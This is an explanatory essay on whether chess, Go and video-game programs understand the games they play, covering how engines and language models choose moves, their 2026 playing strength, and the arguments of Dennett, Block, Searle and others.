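# Whether game-playing AI systems understand the games they play

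## Game-playing programs and what there is to understand in a game

Chess and Go are board games for two players, with no dice and no hidden information. In chess, each side tries to checkmate the other's king, attacking it so that no legal move can save it. In Go, the players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the one who surrounds more of the board wins. Computers have beaten the best humans at both. IBM's Deep Blue won its match against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, on 11 May 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean professional Lee Sedol at Go in 2016.

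A program of this kind can beat every human at chess without being able to explain what chess is. Stockfish, a free program that runs on a laptop, takes in a position and outputs a move and a numerical evaluation of the position. It cannot answer questions. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) calls such programs "silent experts". *The Game Is Not over Yet* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) points out that Go programs similarly give an estimated chance of winning, and possibly an estimated score, but no reasons.

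Egri-Nagy and Törmänen add that human Go players, like machines, often can't give reasons for their moves. They find their knowledge hard to put into words and often say only that a move felt right. But a grandmaster who cannot explain a move can still tell a stranger that chess is a game, that the aim is to checkmate the king, and that checkmate ends the game. Knowing these things does not make anyone a strong player, and a program may play well without knowing any of them.

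### How the programs choose a move

The simplest case is the endgame tablebase, a stored table of the result under perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left (at most seven in the largest complete sets for chess). Its builders start by marking every checkmate position as a loss for the side to move. They then mark a position as a win if some move leads to a lost position for the opponent, and as a loss if every move gives the opponent a win. They repeat these steps until they can mark no new positions, and the remaining positions are draws. To play, the program lists the legal moves, looks up the result after each and picks the best. The tables also store the distance to some goal, because a player could otherwise move pieces back and forth forever in a won position. The builders supplied both the rules and the aim when they computed the table. Stockfish has supported one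 such set, the Syzygy tables, since version 6.

No table covers the whole of chess, so a search engine works out its move during the game. It generates the legal moves, then the replies to each, then the replies to those, and scores the positions where it stops. It passes the scores back up on the assumption that each side picks what is best for itself. If $e(p)$ is the score of position $p$ for the side to move, and $p_m$ is the position after move $m$, then the value of $p$ at a depth of $d$ single moves is

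$$V_0(p)=e(p),\qquad V_d(p)=\max_m\,[-V_{d-1}(p_m)].$$

The minus sign is there because what is good for one side is bad for the other. Suppose a queen can take a pawn. At depth one, the capture looks like a gain of 100 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn, the usual unit). At depth two, the search finds a reply that takes the queen, worth about nine pawns, and the move's score falls to −800. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning lets the engine drop a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already examined.

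According to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, a popular history, Deep Blue had a guide to opening moves and a scoring system that drew on the knowledge of the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, and it searched some 200 million possible moves a second. Stockfish still searches, but its developers have replaced the handwritten scoring system with a neural network. In both engines, the programmers write the rules into the part that generates moves and the aim into the scores, with checkmate scored highest. The procedure doesn't require a computer. Alan Turing wrote a chess program before he had a machine to run it on, and used instructions on sheets of paper.

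This method worked poorly for Go, because each position allows too many moves and nobody could write a good scoring function. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe two earlier attempts. Programmers first coded human expertise as patterns, but these began to contradict one another as their number grew. Programmers then had the computer finish the game from a given position thousands of times with random legal moves and count the wins. This procedure reached strong amateur level.

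AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess, is a self-play network: a neural network trained on games against itself. Given a position, the network puts out a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A search then makes many passes through the possible continuations, at each step following the move with the highest value of

$$Q(m)+c\,P(m)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(m)},$$

where $Q(m)$ is the average result of move $m$ so far, $P(m)$ the network's probability for it, $N$ the number of passes through the position, $n(m)$ the number that tried $m$, and $c$ a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates as likely and the search has hardly tried. When a pass reaches a new position, the network's estimate goes back up the line and changes the averages. In a match the program plays the move with the most passes. Training then adjusts the network so that its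 probabilities come closer to the search's own counts and its estimates closer to the actual results. The programmers supply the rules as code that lists legal moves and detects the end of the game. They supply the aim as a reward function, the rule that assigns the number a learning system is trained to maximise: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Once training is over, the search is partly dispensable. The chess network that Bhaskar and colleagues use, from the open-source Leela project, plays at a near-superhuman level without looking ahead at all.

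An agent trained on a video game typically gets less help. It receives the images on the screen, a set of buttons and a number. At first it presses buttons more or less at random. When the number goes up, training makes the preceding presses more likely in similar situations, and after millions of frames the agent can play very well. The rules stay inside the game program, and the agent encounters them only as patterns in how the images and the number change. The designers set the aim by choosing which number to reward, usually the game's own score.

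A language model is a network trained to continue text. It wasn't designed for games, but its training text includes chess books, forum arguments and many recorded games. For it to play, someone has to turn the game into text. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a line of notation for the position, the side to move, a list of the legal moves and a one-sentence instruction, "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) has the model play whole games. At each turn the model can request the board, request the legal moves or name a move, and separate software checks the move and updates the board. So the rules come partly from the training text, partly from the prompt and partly from the software that checks the moves. The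 aim comes from the instruction and from whatever the training text conveys about what chess players try to do.

### How strong they are in 2026

Chess engines are still improving, mostly in games against each other. Stockfish's developers say that version 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18, which had gained up to 46 points over its predecessor. On the Elo scale, a player who is $D$ points stronger has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$, so a 44-point advantage gives an expected score of about 56 per cent. According to Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, the "almost unanimous" answer in 2020 to whether humans could catch up in Go was no.

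General-purpose language models are much weaker at chess. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate a rating of 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster in fast games on the website Lichess. If those figures share a scale, Gemini would score about five points in a hundred games against that grandmaster. The models' ratings are still much higher than in late 2025, when Kolasani and colleagues rated OpenAI's o3 at 758 on a low reasoning setting and found that most models could not reliably beat an opponent who moved at random.

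Language models did worse in other tests from 2026. In *ChessArena*, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models play more than 800 games, and none of them beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at human amateur level. Lesort and colleagues tested mostly cheap models and found that the best of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved about 55 per cent of their puzzles. The studies use different models, prompts and opponents, so a rating of this kind applies to a model in a particular set-up. There is less evidence for Go. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that early in 2026 Game Arena, the platform on which Google DeepMind and Kaggle compare models, had rankings for chess, poker and the party game Werewolf, and that Gemini models led all three.

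Language models are thus roughly the opposite of engines, since they can describe chess at length but play it much less well. Bhaskar and colleagues' system, QUEEN, connects a small language model to the Leela network. It writes out reasons for its moves and reaches a rating of 2697. Most of its strength comes from the engine. The news site Novaknown, in *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), cites the paper's ratings of 2987 for the chess network alone and 514 for the language model alone. The language model lost all 32 of the games it played without the network.

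### Five things a player may grasp

"Understanding chess" covers several different achievements, and a child learning the game, such as a six-year-old girl whose grandfather is teaching her, will often have some of them but not others.

Within a week she knows the rules and makes almost only legal moves. She cannot yet read positions, though, and she loses a piece every few turns because she does not notice that he is attacking it. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses a similar program as its lower bound. The program picks at random among the legal moves, which amounts to knowing the rules with no strategy. Stockfish, by contrast, is excellent at judging positions, but its judgement does not depend on whether the rules could have produced them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a test position with a white pawn on White's first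 rank, which is impossible because white pawns start on the second rank and only move forward. Stockfish scored it at +511 centipawns, a large advantage for White.

The aim of a game is another thing to understand. For a while the girl captures whatever she can, and passes up a checkmate to take a bishop. She can recite what checkmate is, but she isn't playing for it. Some of the older language models in Kolasani and colleagues' test look a little like her. Against an opponent who moved at random, Qwen2.5-Max never lost a game by breaking the format or failing to find a legal move, but it never won either. It drew 96.7 per cent of its games, which averaged 197 single moves out of a permitted 200. These results alone can't show whether the model failed to grasp the aim or grasped it but lacked the skill to achieve it.

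Understanding chess also includes understanding that it is a game. The girl may try hard to checkmate her grandfather and still think that he took her queen because he is cross with her. Or she may think that the rules of chess are orders, like the rule about bedtime, when in fact two people accept them for the sake of playing. Her younger brother, who doesn't know how a knight moves, may understand this better than she does, because he has watched them at the board and can see that they are playing and that nobody is in trouble.

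Finally, a player has to know when to stop. Some reasons to stop are part of the game, such as checkmate, a draw or a resignation. Others come from outside it, such as supper being ready, the grandfather feeling unwell, or a smell of burning from the kitchen. A child can be perfect at recognizing the first kind and very bad at recognizing the second. Most programs don't have to recognize either, because other software detects the end of the game and a person decides when to switch the program off.

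### Three uses of "understand"

People also mean different things by "understand". Often they mean being able to do something well. A teacher says that a pupil understands rook endings when the pupil wins them. *ChessQA* (2025), a set of test questions for language models, evaluates "chess understanding", by which it means performance on the questions. In this sense, Stockfish understands chess positions better than any human.

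A second use of "understand" requires an internal grasp that explains the performance. If two pupils give the same correct answer, but one worked it out and the other saw the answer sheet, we say that only the first understood. Moves alone can mislead an observer about this kind of understanding. In the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue made a strange sacrifice. Kasparov could find no reason for a machine to play it and suspected that a human had intervened. According to Distillations, Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, explained much later that the program had failed to settle on a best move and had fallen back on a random one.

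In the third use, understanding a game means being conscious of the position and of what one is trying to do, and perhaps caring about the outcome. The same history covers this dispute within the field. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist, defines general intelligence by behaviour, as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", while the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer could produce all the right responses without understanding any of them.

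Disputes about game programs often depend on which sense of "understand" the speaker has in mind. Someone who says that Stockfish understands chess may mean that it wins, and someone who says that it understands nothing may mean that it is not aware of anything, so the two may agree on every fact about it. It also helps to ask what the program is supposed to understand. In the first sense, a tablebase perfectly understands the positions it covers, but hardly anyone would credit it with awareness that chess is a game. Even people who agree that they mean an internal grasp of the positions can disagree about whether winning is good evidence of it.

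## Whether skilled play proves understanding

Winning is weaker evidence of understanding in a machine than in a pupil. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the best way to predict a chess computer's moves is to credit it with beliefs about the board and a desire to win. The philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine that looked up its answers could do everything an intelligent being does and still have no intelligence. Endgame tablebases are small-scale versions of Block's machine, so chess offers a way to check his argument against existing programs.

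### Predicting a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. Someone who takes the physical stance traces the electrical events through the machine until it prints a move, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. Someone who takes the design stance works out the move from the program's instructions, assuming that no part breaks down. Someone who takes the intentional stance ignores the machinery and expects the most rational move, given the goals and rules of chess and the information the computer has. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for anyone, including their designers, to predict from their circuits or programs, so an opponent's best hope was to look for the most rational move.

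Suppose a player has left her queen where the computer's bishop can take it for nothing. She knows nothing about the program, but she expects to lose the queen because she assumes that the computer has information about where it stands and has the goal of winning. Dennett says it is a small step from here to calling the computer's information beliefs and its goals desires. Having information in this sense takes more than storing it. A sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English possesses its contents only in a weak sense, whereas the computer uses its information to choose a move.

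Dennett did not claim to have shown that the computer really has beliefs. The predictions are the same whether one calls its states beliefs, belief-analogues or something else. He called the computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" because, unlike any person or animal, it is a chess-playing machine. A person can choose the stance that suits the task, taking the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

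The 1971 paper also limits what a successful prediction can prove. The player foresaw the capture without a theory of how the program works, so her success can't support one. Dennett says that a scientist who explains behaviour by what a system knows or wants takes out a loan of intelligence. The scientist must repay it by finding a mechanism that produces the behaviour without relying on another knower inside the system. So by Dennett's account, if "understanding" means an internal grasp that explains the moves, the intentional stance doesn't settle whether the program understands the game.

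*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) quotes and examines another of Dennett's chess examples, in which a designer said of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the program amounted to the statement "I should get my queen out early", and the tendency came from parts that did other things.

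Cummins describes two ways a chess program could bring its queen out early without an instruction to do so. It might consider its pieces from least to most valuable and turn to the queen only when it has found no acceptable move with the others. If its scoring rewards aggression, which suits the middle of the game, few early moves with the lesser pieces will score high enough, and it will reach the queen too soon. Or it might control the centre so poorly that good opponents regularly force it to bring out the queen to protect its knights. Even a program with an explicit instruction to deploy the queen early does not, in Cummins's view, believe that it should. It executes the instruction much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. A belief has to be available as a premise in reasoning and open to correction by evidence, and the instruction is neither. The program's record of where the pieces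 stand comes closer to being a belief.

The designer's remark predicts about equally well how each of these programs plays against good opponents. Against weak opponents, the program with poor tactics would presumably leave its queen on its starting square, so a wider variety of games could distinguish some of the programs.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that no amount of varied testing would be enough to prove that a machine is intelligent. He was criticizing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that two parties could type within an hour and in which one party always makes sense. The list would be enormous but finite. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that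 begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Block concluded that this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it could answer anything sensibly.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He claims only that some mechanisms are too simple to produce intelligent behaviour, and he allows that Martians with mental mechanisms quite different from ours could be intelligent.

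A chess story shows that the everyday concept of intelligence depends on how someone produces a result, as well as on the result itself. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. He will score one point out of two, from a win and a loss or from two draws. That is remarkable against such opponents, but anyone who learns of the trick stops thinking that Jones is good at chess.

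### Endgame tables as a real case

Nobody can build Block's conversational machine, but programmers have been building its chess counterpart since the 1970s. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, gives the example of a table that M. R. B. Clarke described in 1977 for the ending of king and pawn against king. It has 98,304 entries (64 × 64 × 24), presumably because each king can stand on any of 64 squares and the table needs only 24 for the pawn, which never stands on the first or last rank and can be mirrored from one half of the board to the other. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs built a table of about 4 million entries for king and queen against king and rook. According to van Emden and Vellino, playing from such a table involves no thought.

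Other philosophers have said the same about the whole game. On the website AskPhilosophers, Heck and Rapaport (2014) answered a reader who asked whether a computer playing from a complete solution of chess would be intelligent. Heck thought it clearly would not be, and Rapaport thought chess too narrow a skill to make anything intelligent. The reader had noticed that imperfect play might show more intelligence than perfect play, which is odd only if better moves must always show more intelligence.

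If Block's machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun, and Block says that all the intelligence the machine exhibits is theirs. Tablebases are different because nobody thought of their moves. Dennett (2006) mentions that a computer discovered a forced win of more than 200 moves without a capture, which nobody had imagined. So a tablebase, unlike Jones, doesn't echo anyone's chess. But Block argues in a footnote that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, because its processing is of the most elementary kind; the same reason applies to chess.

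A programmer doesn't have to use a table, however. According to van Emden and Vellino, there are four ways to program the ending of queen against rook.

| Method | Stored in advance | Worked out at each move |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | A move for every position | Nothing beyond finding the entry |
| Full search | The rules of chess | Every line of play to the end of the game |
| Rules for moves | Classes of positions, each with a move | Which class the position belongs to |
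| Rules for stages | Classes of positions, each with a short-term goal | The class, then the lines of play up to that goal |

Dividing a chess ending into stages greatly reduces the search. An expert might make driving the enemy king to the edge of the board the goal of one stage. With ten possible moves at each turn, a search 20 turns deep covers about $10^{20}$ lines of play, whereas four searches of five turns each cover $4\times10^{5}$. All four methods can play the ending correctly if programmed properly, and an observer who sees only a won game can't tell which method was used.

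### One rule in place of many entries

The ending of king and pawn against king shows what it means to replace a table with rules. Suppose White has a king on h1 and a pawn on a5, and Black has only a king, on e5. (Letters name the columns, from a on White's left to h on the right, and numbers name the rows, counted from White's side.) If the pawn reaches a8, three moves away, it becomes a queen and White wins easily. White's king is too far away to help, so the game is a race between the pawn and the Black king.

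If it is Black's turn, the king catches the pawn and the game is a draw. The king goes to d6, the pawn to a6, the king to c7, the pawn to a7 and the king to b7. Whatever White does next, Black captures the pawn or the new queen. If it is White's turn, the pawn goes to a6, the king to d6, the pawn to a7 and the king to c7. The pawn then becomes a queen on a8, and the king can't take it because it is two squares away.

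Chess players have a shortcut called the rule of the square. They picture a square with the pawn's path as one side, here with its corners at a5, a8, d8 and d5. The Black king catches the pawn if it stands inside the square, or if it is Black's turn and the king can step inside. On e5 the king is one step outside, so the result depends on whose turn it is. To put this in symbols, let $n$ be the number of moves the pawn needs and $D$ the number of moves the Black king needs to reach the promotion square, which is the larger of its distances in files and in ranks. The king catches the pawn if

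$$D\le n \text{ (White to move)},\qquad D\le n+1 \text{ (Black to move)}.$$

In the example $n=3$ and $D=\max(4,3)=4$, so the king fails with White to move and succeeds with Black to move.

With the pawn on a5 and the White king on h1, the Black king has 58 legal squares when it is White's turn and 59 when it is Black's. A table needs 117 entries for these positions, and the rule gets all of them right. It also works with the White king on many other squares. It doesn't cover the whole ending, because a White king near the pawn can protect it or drive the Black king away, and a pawn on its starting square can advance two squares. Players have further rules for those cases. Clarke looked for a complete set, and a bibliography by Marsland lists his paper with D. F. Beal, *Economical and Provably Correct Algorithms for King and Pawn against King* (1979).

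### The human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, cared less about whether a program thinks than about whether people can follow what it does. As van Emden and Vellino explain his idea, a person can understand a full search, since it contains little more than the rules of chess. But nobody could carry one out, because human short-term memory can hold only a few moves ahead. Anyone could find the best move in a printed lookup table, as in a telephone directory, but they wouldn't know why it is best. If a program uses rules for moves or for stages, and its classes of positions make sense to people, a person can both understand the procedure and carry it out. Michie called this overlap the human window.

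At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters tried to win the chess ending of queen against rook against Ken Thompson's table, which defended perfectly with the rook. Hans Berliner was a former world champion of correspondence chess, and Lawrence Day was the Canadian champion. Masters can normally count on winning this ending against human opponents, but Berliner and Day tried many times and failed. They then wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence. Thompson couldn't explain them, and the program couldn't provide them, because the table contained only moves.

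The journalist Frederic Friedel recalls similar games in *How God plays chess* (2018), although he dates Thompson's table to the early 1980s and Michie had written up the Toronto games by October 1977. By his account, the American champion Walter Browne failed to win with the queen. So did two world champions, Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, although they made only a hurried attempt in a press room. Peter Leko, then a 14-year-old prodigy staying at Friedel's house, also failed, but he worked out a strategy in his head that night and played the win flawlessly at breakfast.

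These are anecdotes, and Friedel doesn't record Leko's strategy. They still show that the masters' ideas about the ending, which they could have explained to any pupil, were good enough to beat people but not perfect defence. The table contained perfect moves but no ideas to explain them. Leko ended up with both the moves and an idea that produced them, and he can't have done that by memorizing millions of positions overnight.

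Michie thought a program's lack of ideas could be dangerous. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens automated a rolling mill and kept its operators on to override the computer if something went wrong. The operators couldn't make sense of what the computer was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working well, and after they learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when they should have.

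### Whether compression amounts to understanding

Understanding an ending can't just be a matter of having a short description of it, even though the rule of the square is much shorter than the table entries it replaces. Friedel reports that a format by the programmer Eugene Nalimov cut the space for endgame tables to an eighth, and that Ronald de Man's Syzygy format of 2013 cut that to a seventh, partly by recording less about each position. Together the two formats made the tables about 56 times smaller, but nobody would say that the programs using them understood the endings any better. The code for a full search is shorter still. Van Emden and Vellino estimate that about 10,000 bytes would be enough to play the whole of chess perfectly, given far more time than anyone has. If the shortest description were the best understanding, everyone who knows the rules of chess would already understand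 it completely.

The description therefore has to be short and take little computation to use. Van Emden and Vellino turn this into an economic argument. A program can save memory by calculating more, or save calculation by storing more, with diminishing returns either way. They infer that the cheapest computer able to play a given ending would run a program somewhere between the table and the full search, using rules for moves or stages, and that concepts therefore save money. They give no measurements, and they admit that any computer on sale can hold the table for queen against rook, so the argument matters only for harder tasks. Stockfish also lies between the two extremes for the whole of chess, but its neural network contains nothing that a grandmaster would recognize as an idea, so a program can be economical and still fall outside the human window.

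Besides economy, the rule of the square gives a player a way to deal with new cases. Someone who sees that the rule describes a race can work out why it fails when the White king is close. She can also apply it to a board with ten ranks, where the pawn on a5 needs five moves, the square is larger, and the Black king on e5 catches the pawn even with White to move. The table for ordinary chess has no entry for this position. A pupil who has only memorized the rule, or a program that only compares $D$ with $n$, may get it wrong by assuming that every pawn promotes on the eighth rank. By Cummins's standard, too, the program executes the rule without knowing it, since it can't use the rule as a premise or revise it. A compact rule is good evidence that an ending contains something to understand, but weaker evidence that a program containing the rule understands it.

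### What the size of a full table proves

A lookup table covering every chess position would be too large to store. Van Emden and Vellino calculate that it would take $10^{51}$ bytes, using an estimate of $10^{50}$ legal positions and allowing ten bytes for each. Thompson told Friedel that just storing the data would require dismantling an entire planetary system. A program that plays well from the starting position must therefore do something other than look up every move.

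Block considered this objection in the case of conversation, where he put the number of strings at $10^{1500}$, and replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable exception refutes a definition even if it could not fit in the universe. (Van Emden and Vellino raise the same objection against the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a similar thought experiment. They count $2^{500}$ possible inputs of 50 words and reduce the number only to $2^{498}$ for the redundancy of language. If text compresses to a quarter of its length, as they assume, the number should be $2^{125}$, or about $4\times10^{37}$, which is still far too many to store.)

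This reply is sound, but someone judging an actual program wants the most likely explanation of its good moves, not a definition, and can ignore machines that nobody could build. Strong play across the whole of chess is therefore evidence against a lookup table, though strong play in a small ending is not. But even strong play across the whole game doesn't rule out a program that examines millions of positions a second with a crude scoring system.

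Block reports that Dennett answered him by amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block objects that this abandons the original position, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If the system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify either, and a chess player who calculates variations faces the explosion at every move. If the system only has to postpone it for long enough, a seven-piece tablebase qualifies.

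Dennett has a better defence in his 1971 paper, which does not claim that a predictable system must have a rich inner life. An opponent can take the intentional stance towards a tablebase and will usually do well by expecting the best move, but she will sometimes be surprised. Thompson told Friedel that in drawn positions his program might give up its queen for a rook, since the game would still be a draw. A player who wanted to win would keep the queen and hope for a mistake. The opponent can revise the desire she ascribes to the program, or she can stop ascribing beliefs and desires to it and predict its moves from a copy of the table.

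A tester can also easily expose a lookup table that could actually be built, by adding a pawn it has no entries for or by asking for a reason. Block's machine would pass such tests only because it stores an answer to everything, which no real builder could achieve. In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, Dennett treats the complaint that machines don't play chess the way people do as an excuse, and asks what would count as really playing it. Van Emden and Vellino suggest a test in which the program plays chess, explains its own moves and comments on its opponent's, and they knew of no program that could pass. Bhaskar and colleagues' QUEEN now writes out reasons, but its strength comes mostly from a separate chess network, so even a convincing reason may not have affected the choice of move. Researchers have to look inside the program to find out whether it did, for instance by training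 small models to predict facts about the game from a network's internal activity.

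## Whether the pieces mean anything to the program

A researcher who could follow every step inside a chess program might still wonder whether any part of it stands for a knight, or whether it only contains marks that the programmers read as knights. Philosophers have approached this question by imagining a person who carries out the program's steps by hand. Alan Turing had already tried something similar with chess.

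### The paper machine

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing described a "paper machine": a man who carries out written instructions with paper, pencil and rubber. Given enough time, such a man can do whatever a computer can. Łupkowski (2019), in *Turing’s 1948 ‘Paper Chess Machine’ Test*, discusses the experiment at the end of the report. A rather poor chess player sits in one room and plays against either another rather poor player or an operator working a chess-playing paper machine in a second room. The first player may find it hard to tell which. Turing had tried a rougher version himself, and wrote that playing against such a machine feels like "pitting one's wits against something alive".

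Turing recommended a mathematician and chess player as the operator, but only for speed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out, the operator doesn't need to know how to play chess, or even that the work has anything to do with it. Suppose the instructions are for a search two single moves deep. The operator receives a line of symbols and uses the instructions to derive thirty or so new lines from it, then a further group of lines from each of those. He uses a table to work out a number for every line in these groups and finds the lowest number in each group. Then he passes out the string that belongs to the group whose lowest number is highest. He may have just captured an undefended queen without knowing that he was playing chess.

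### Searle's chess room

John Searle built an argument on a situation like this in "I Married a Computer", his 1999 review in The New York Review of Books of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. A man who doesn't know chess sits locked in a room with a rule book. People outside pass him symbols which, unknown to him, represent chess positions. He looks up what to do and passes back more symbols. If the book is good enough he wins his games, and the people outside conclude that he understands chess. Searle says they are totally mistaken. The argument has three steps:

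1. If running a chess program were enough for understanding chess, anyone who ran it would understand chess.
2. The man runs the program and does not understand chess.
3. So running the program is not enough, and no computer understands chess just because it runs one.

The second step depends on Searle's claim that Deep Blue's symbols represent pieces and moves because its programmers use them that way. As far as the machine is concerned, he says, they could equally represent "baseball plays or dance steps or numbers or nothing at all". The man in the room has only the symbols' shapes to go by. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle 1980) uses "formal" in this sense in the original version of the argument, the Chinese room, where the operator follows English instructions for answering questions in Chinese and identifies the symbols purely by their shapes.

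Searle's objection applies to every program, however sophisticated, whereas Block's applied only to machines that are too simple, such as one that looks up its answers. He makes no exception for neural networks, since a machine that manipulates symbols can carry out any computation that a network can. A man with unlimited time could do AlphaZero's calculations by hand and learn nothing about Go. But this conclusion is narrower than Searle's remark that Deep Blue "does not know anything", since it leaves open that a machine could understand chess because of something other than its program. Searle himself regards the brain as a machine that thinks.

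### The systems reply

Kurzweil answered in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed six weeks later. He wrote that the man is only the central processor, and that the understanding is spread across the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. Similarly, Kurzweil understands English even though none of his neurons do. Philosophers call this the systems reply. On this view, the second step fails because the man is only part of what runs the program.

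Searle answered in 1980 by proposing that the man memorize the rule book and do all the work in his head. The man is then the whole system, and he still doesn't know what the symbols mean. Searle gave Kurzweil a second answer in 1999, saying that the man doesn't understand because he can't get from the symbols to their meaning, and that the whole computer can't either.

Searle's critics doubt that memorizing the program makes the man identical with the system. The philosopher Jack Copeland argues that something in the man's head might understand without the man doing so, just as parts of the brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball while the catcher knows nothing about them. David Cole points out that the answers from the Chinese room aren't Searle's own. If someone asks about breakfast, the reply won't describe what Searle ate. Likewise, a timid man who has memorized a chess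 program may still write down a move that sacrifices the queen, because his character has no effect on the play. Cole infers that any understanding the program creates would belong to someone other than the man, so the man's ignorance isn't evidence against such understanding.

This shows a gap in Searle's argument, but it gives no reason to think that a chess program creates an understanding mind. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a person carrying out instructions could produce a disembodied understanding without ever noticing it.

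Memorizing the program is also weaker evidence against understanding in chess than in Chinese. Searle's evidence that the man knows no Chinese is that he can't tell that a certain word means hamburger. The man who has memorized a chess program knows which changes each symbol allows and which of them the program selects, and the symbols have no meaning outside the game for him to miss. In ImperialViolet's *jon searle i married a computer* (2002), a blogger objects that the man would start to recognize patterns and remember results, and asks when he would really be playing chess. Searle could answer that the man has then learned something that running the program didn't require, but it would be hard to say what that knowledge is about, if not chess.

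### What a knight refers to

In *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, the philosopher Holger Lyre (2019) explains why chess differs from Chinese by arguing that a symbol can have meaning in two ways. One way is by referring to something, as the word "tree" refers to trees, and a learner cannot discover this from grammar alone. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated this with someone who tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each entry leads only to more symbols. Harnad called the question of how symbols connect with anything else the symbol grounding problem.

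A chess knight has meaning through its functional role. It moves two squares in one direction and one to the side, and it can jump over whatever is in between. Its shape matters only for telling it apart from the other pieces, so a salt cellar can replace a missing knight. Since a knight refers to nothing outside chess, a system that captures its role may have all the meaning the game contains. According to Lyre, the question of reference doesn't arise with the stones in Go.

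Lyre nevertheless denies that Deep Blue played chess. He says it manipulated symbols by built-in rules and worked through combinations as no human player could, and he thinks Block's objection applies to it directly. He finds the objection much less convincing against AlphaGo, which learned first from a database of human moves and then from games against itself.

This contrast is weaker than Lyre suggests. Deep Blue searched for its moves rather than looking them up. A symbol's functional role also depends on what it does in the system, not on how it came to do it, and Lyre himself later grants that Deep Blue's symbols have the functional roles of chess pieces. The later networks learned how to use the pieces well, which Deep Blue's programmers had written into its scoring system, but they did not learn the rules for themselves.

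Lyre's other example is the video game Breakout, which an earlier DeepMind program called DQN learned to play. The player moves a racket to bounce a ball against a wall, and each hit removes a brick. A person recognizes the racket, ball and wall at once from experience with real ones. DQN received only patterns of pixels. It still learned to dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, where the ball knocks out many bricks in a row.

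Lyre suggests that DQN may have learned to pick out stable patterns among the pixels and connect them with regular behaviour. It would then have the concept of a ball in the functional sense, as the thing that travels in straight lines, bounces, and must not get past the racket. Lyre says confirming this would require an analysis of the network's higher layers. High scores can't confirm it, and the failures of such agents on slightly altered versions of Breakout are a reason to doubt it.

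### Winning, opponents and games

A simpler game shows how much functional role can settle. Two players take turns to claim a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This seems to be a test of mental arithmetic until someone writes the numbers in a square:

$$\begin{matrix}2&7&6\\9&5&1\\4&3&8\end{matrix}$$

Suppose two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three square so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three numbers does. Claiming numbers is therefore the same as marking squares in noughts and crosses. A program that plays one game perfectly also plays the other perfectly, and its calculations don't determine which one it is playing.

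Searle is right that symbols can have more than one interpretation, but they can't stand for anything at all. Deep Blue's symbols could represent dance steps only if the dance had 64 places and 32 dancers who moved by the rules of chess, and that dance would be a game of chess with people as pieces. Functional role therefore defines a knight about as well as anyone could want.

A chess engine's score captures only part of what "win" means. The engine treats a win as the outcome with the highest score. Suppose a programmer reverses the sign of the scores, so that the program chooses moves that lead to its own checkmate. It might be playing chess and trying to lose, or it might be playing a variant in which the checkmated player wins. Nothing in the engine distinguishes the two. A father who lets his daughter beat him at chess could make the same moves as someone playing the variant, but he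 would describe the result differently and would probably hide what he was doing. The score marks an outcome to aim for, and someone who has won at snap or tennis already knows the rest of what "win" means before learning chess.

Searle made a similar claim in a newspaper article about Watson, IBM's quiz program. Warthen's *Just FYI* quotes the headline, "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'"

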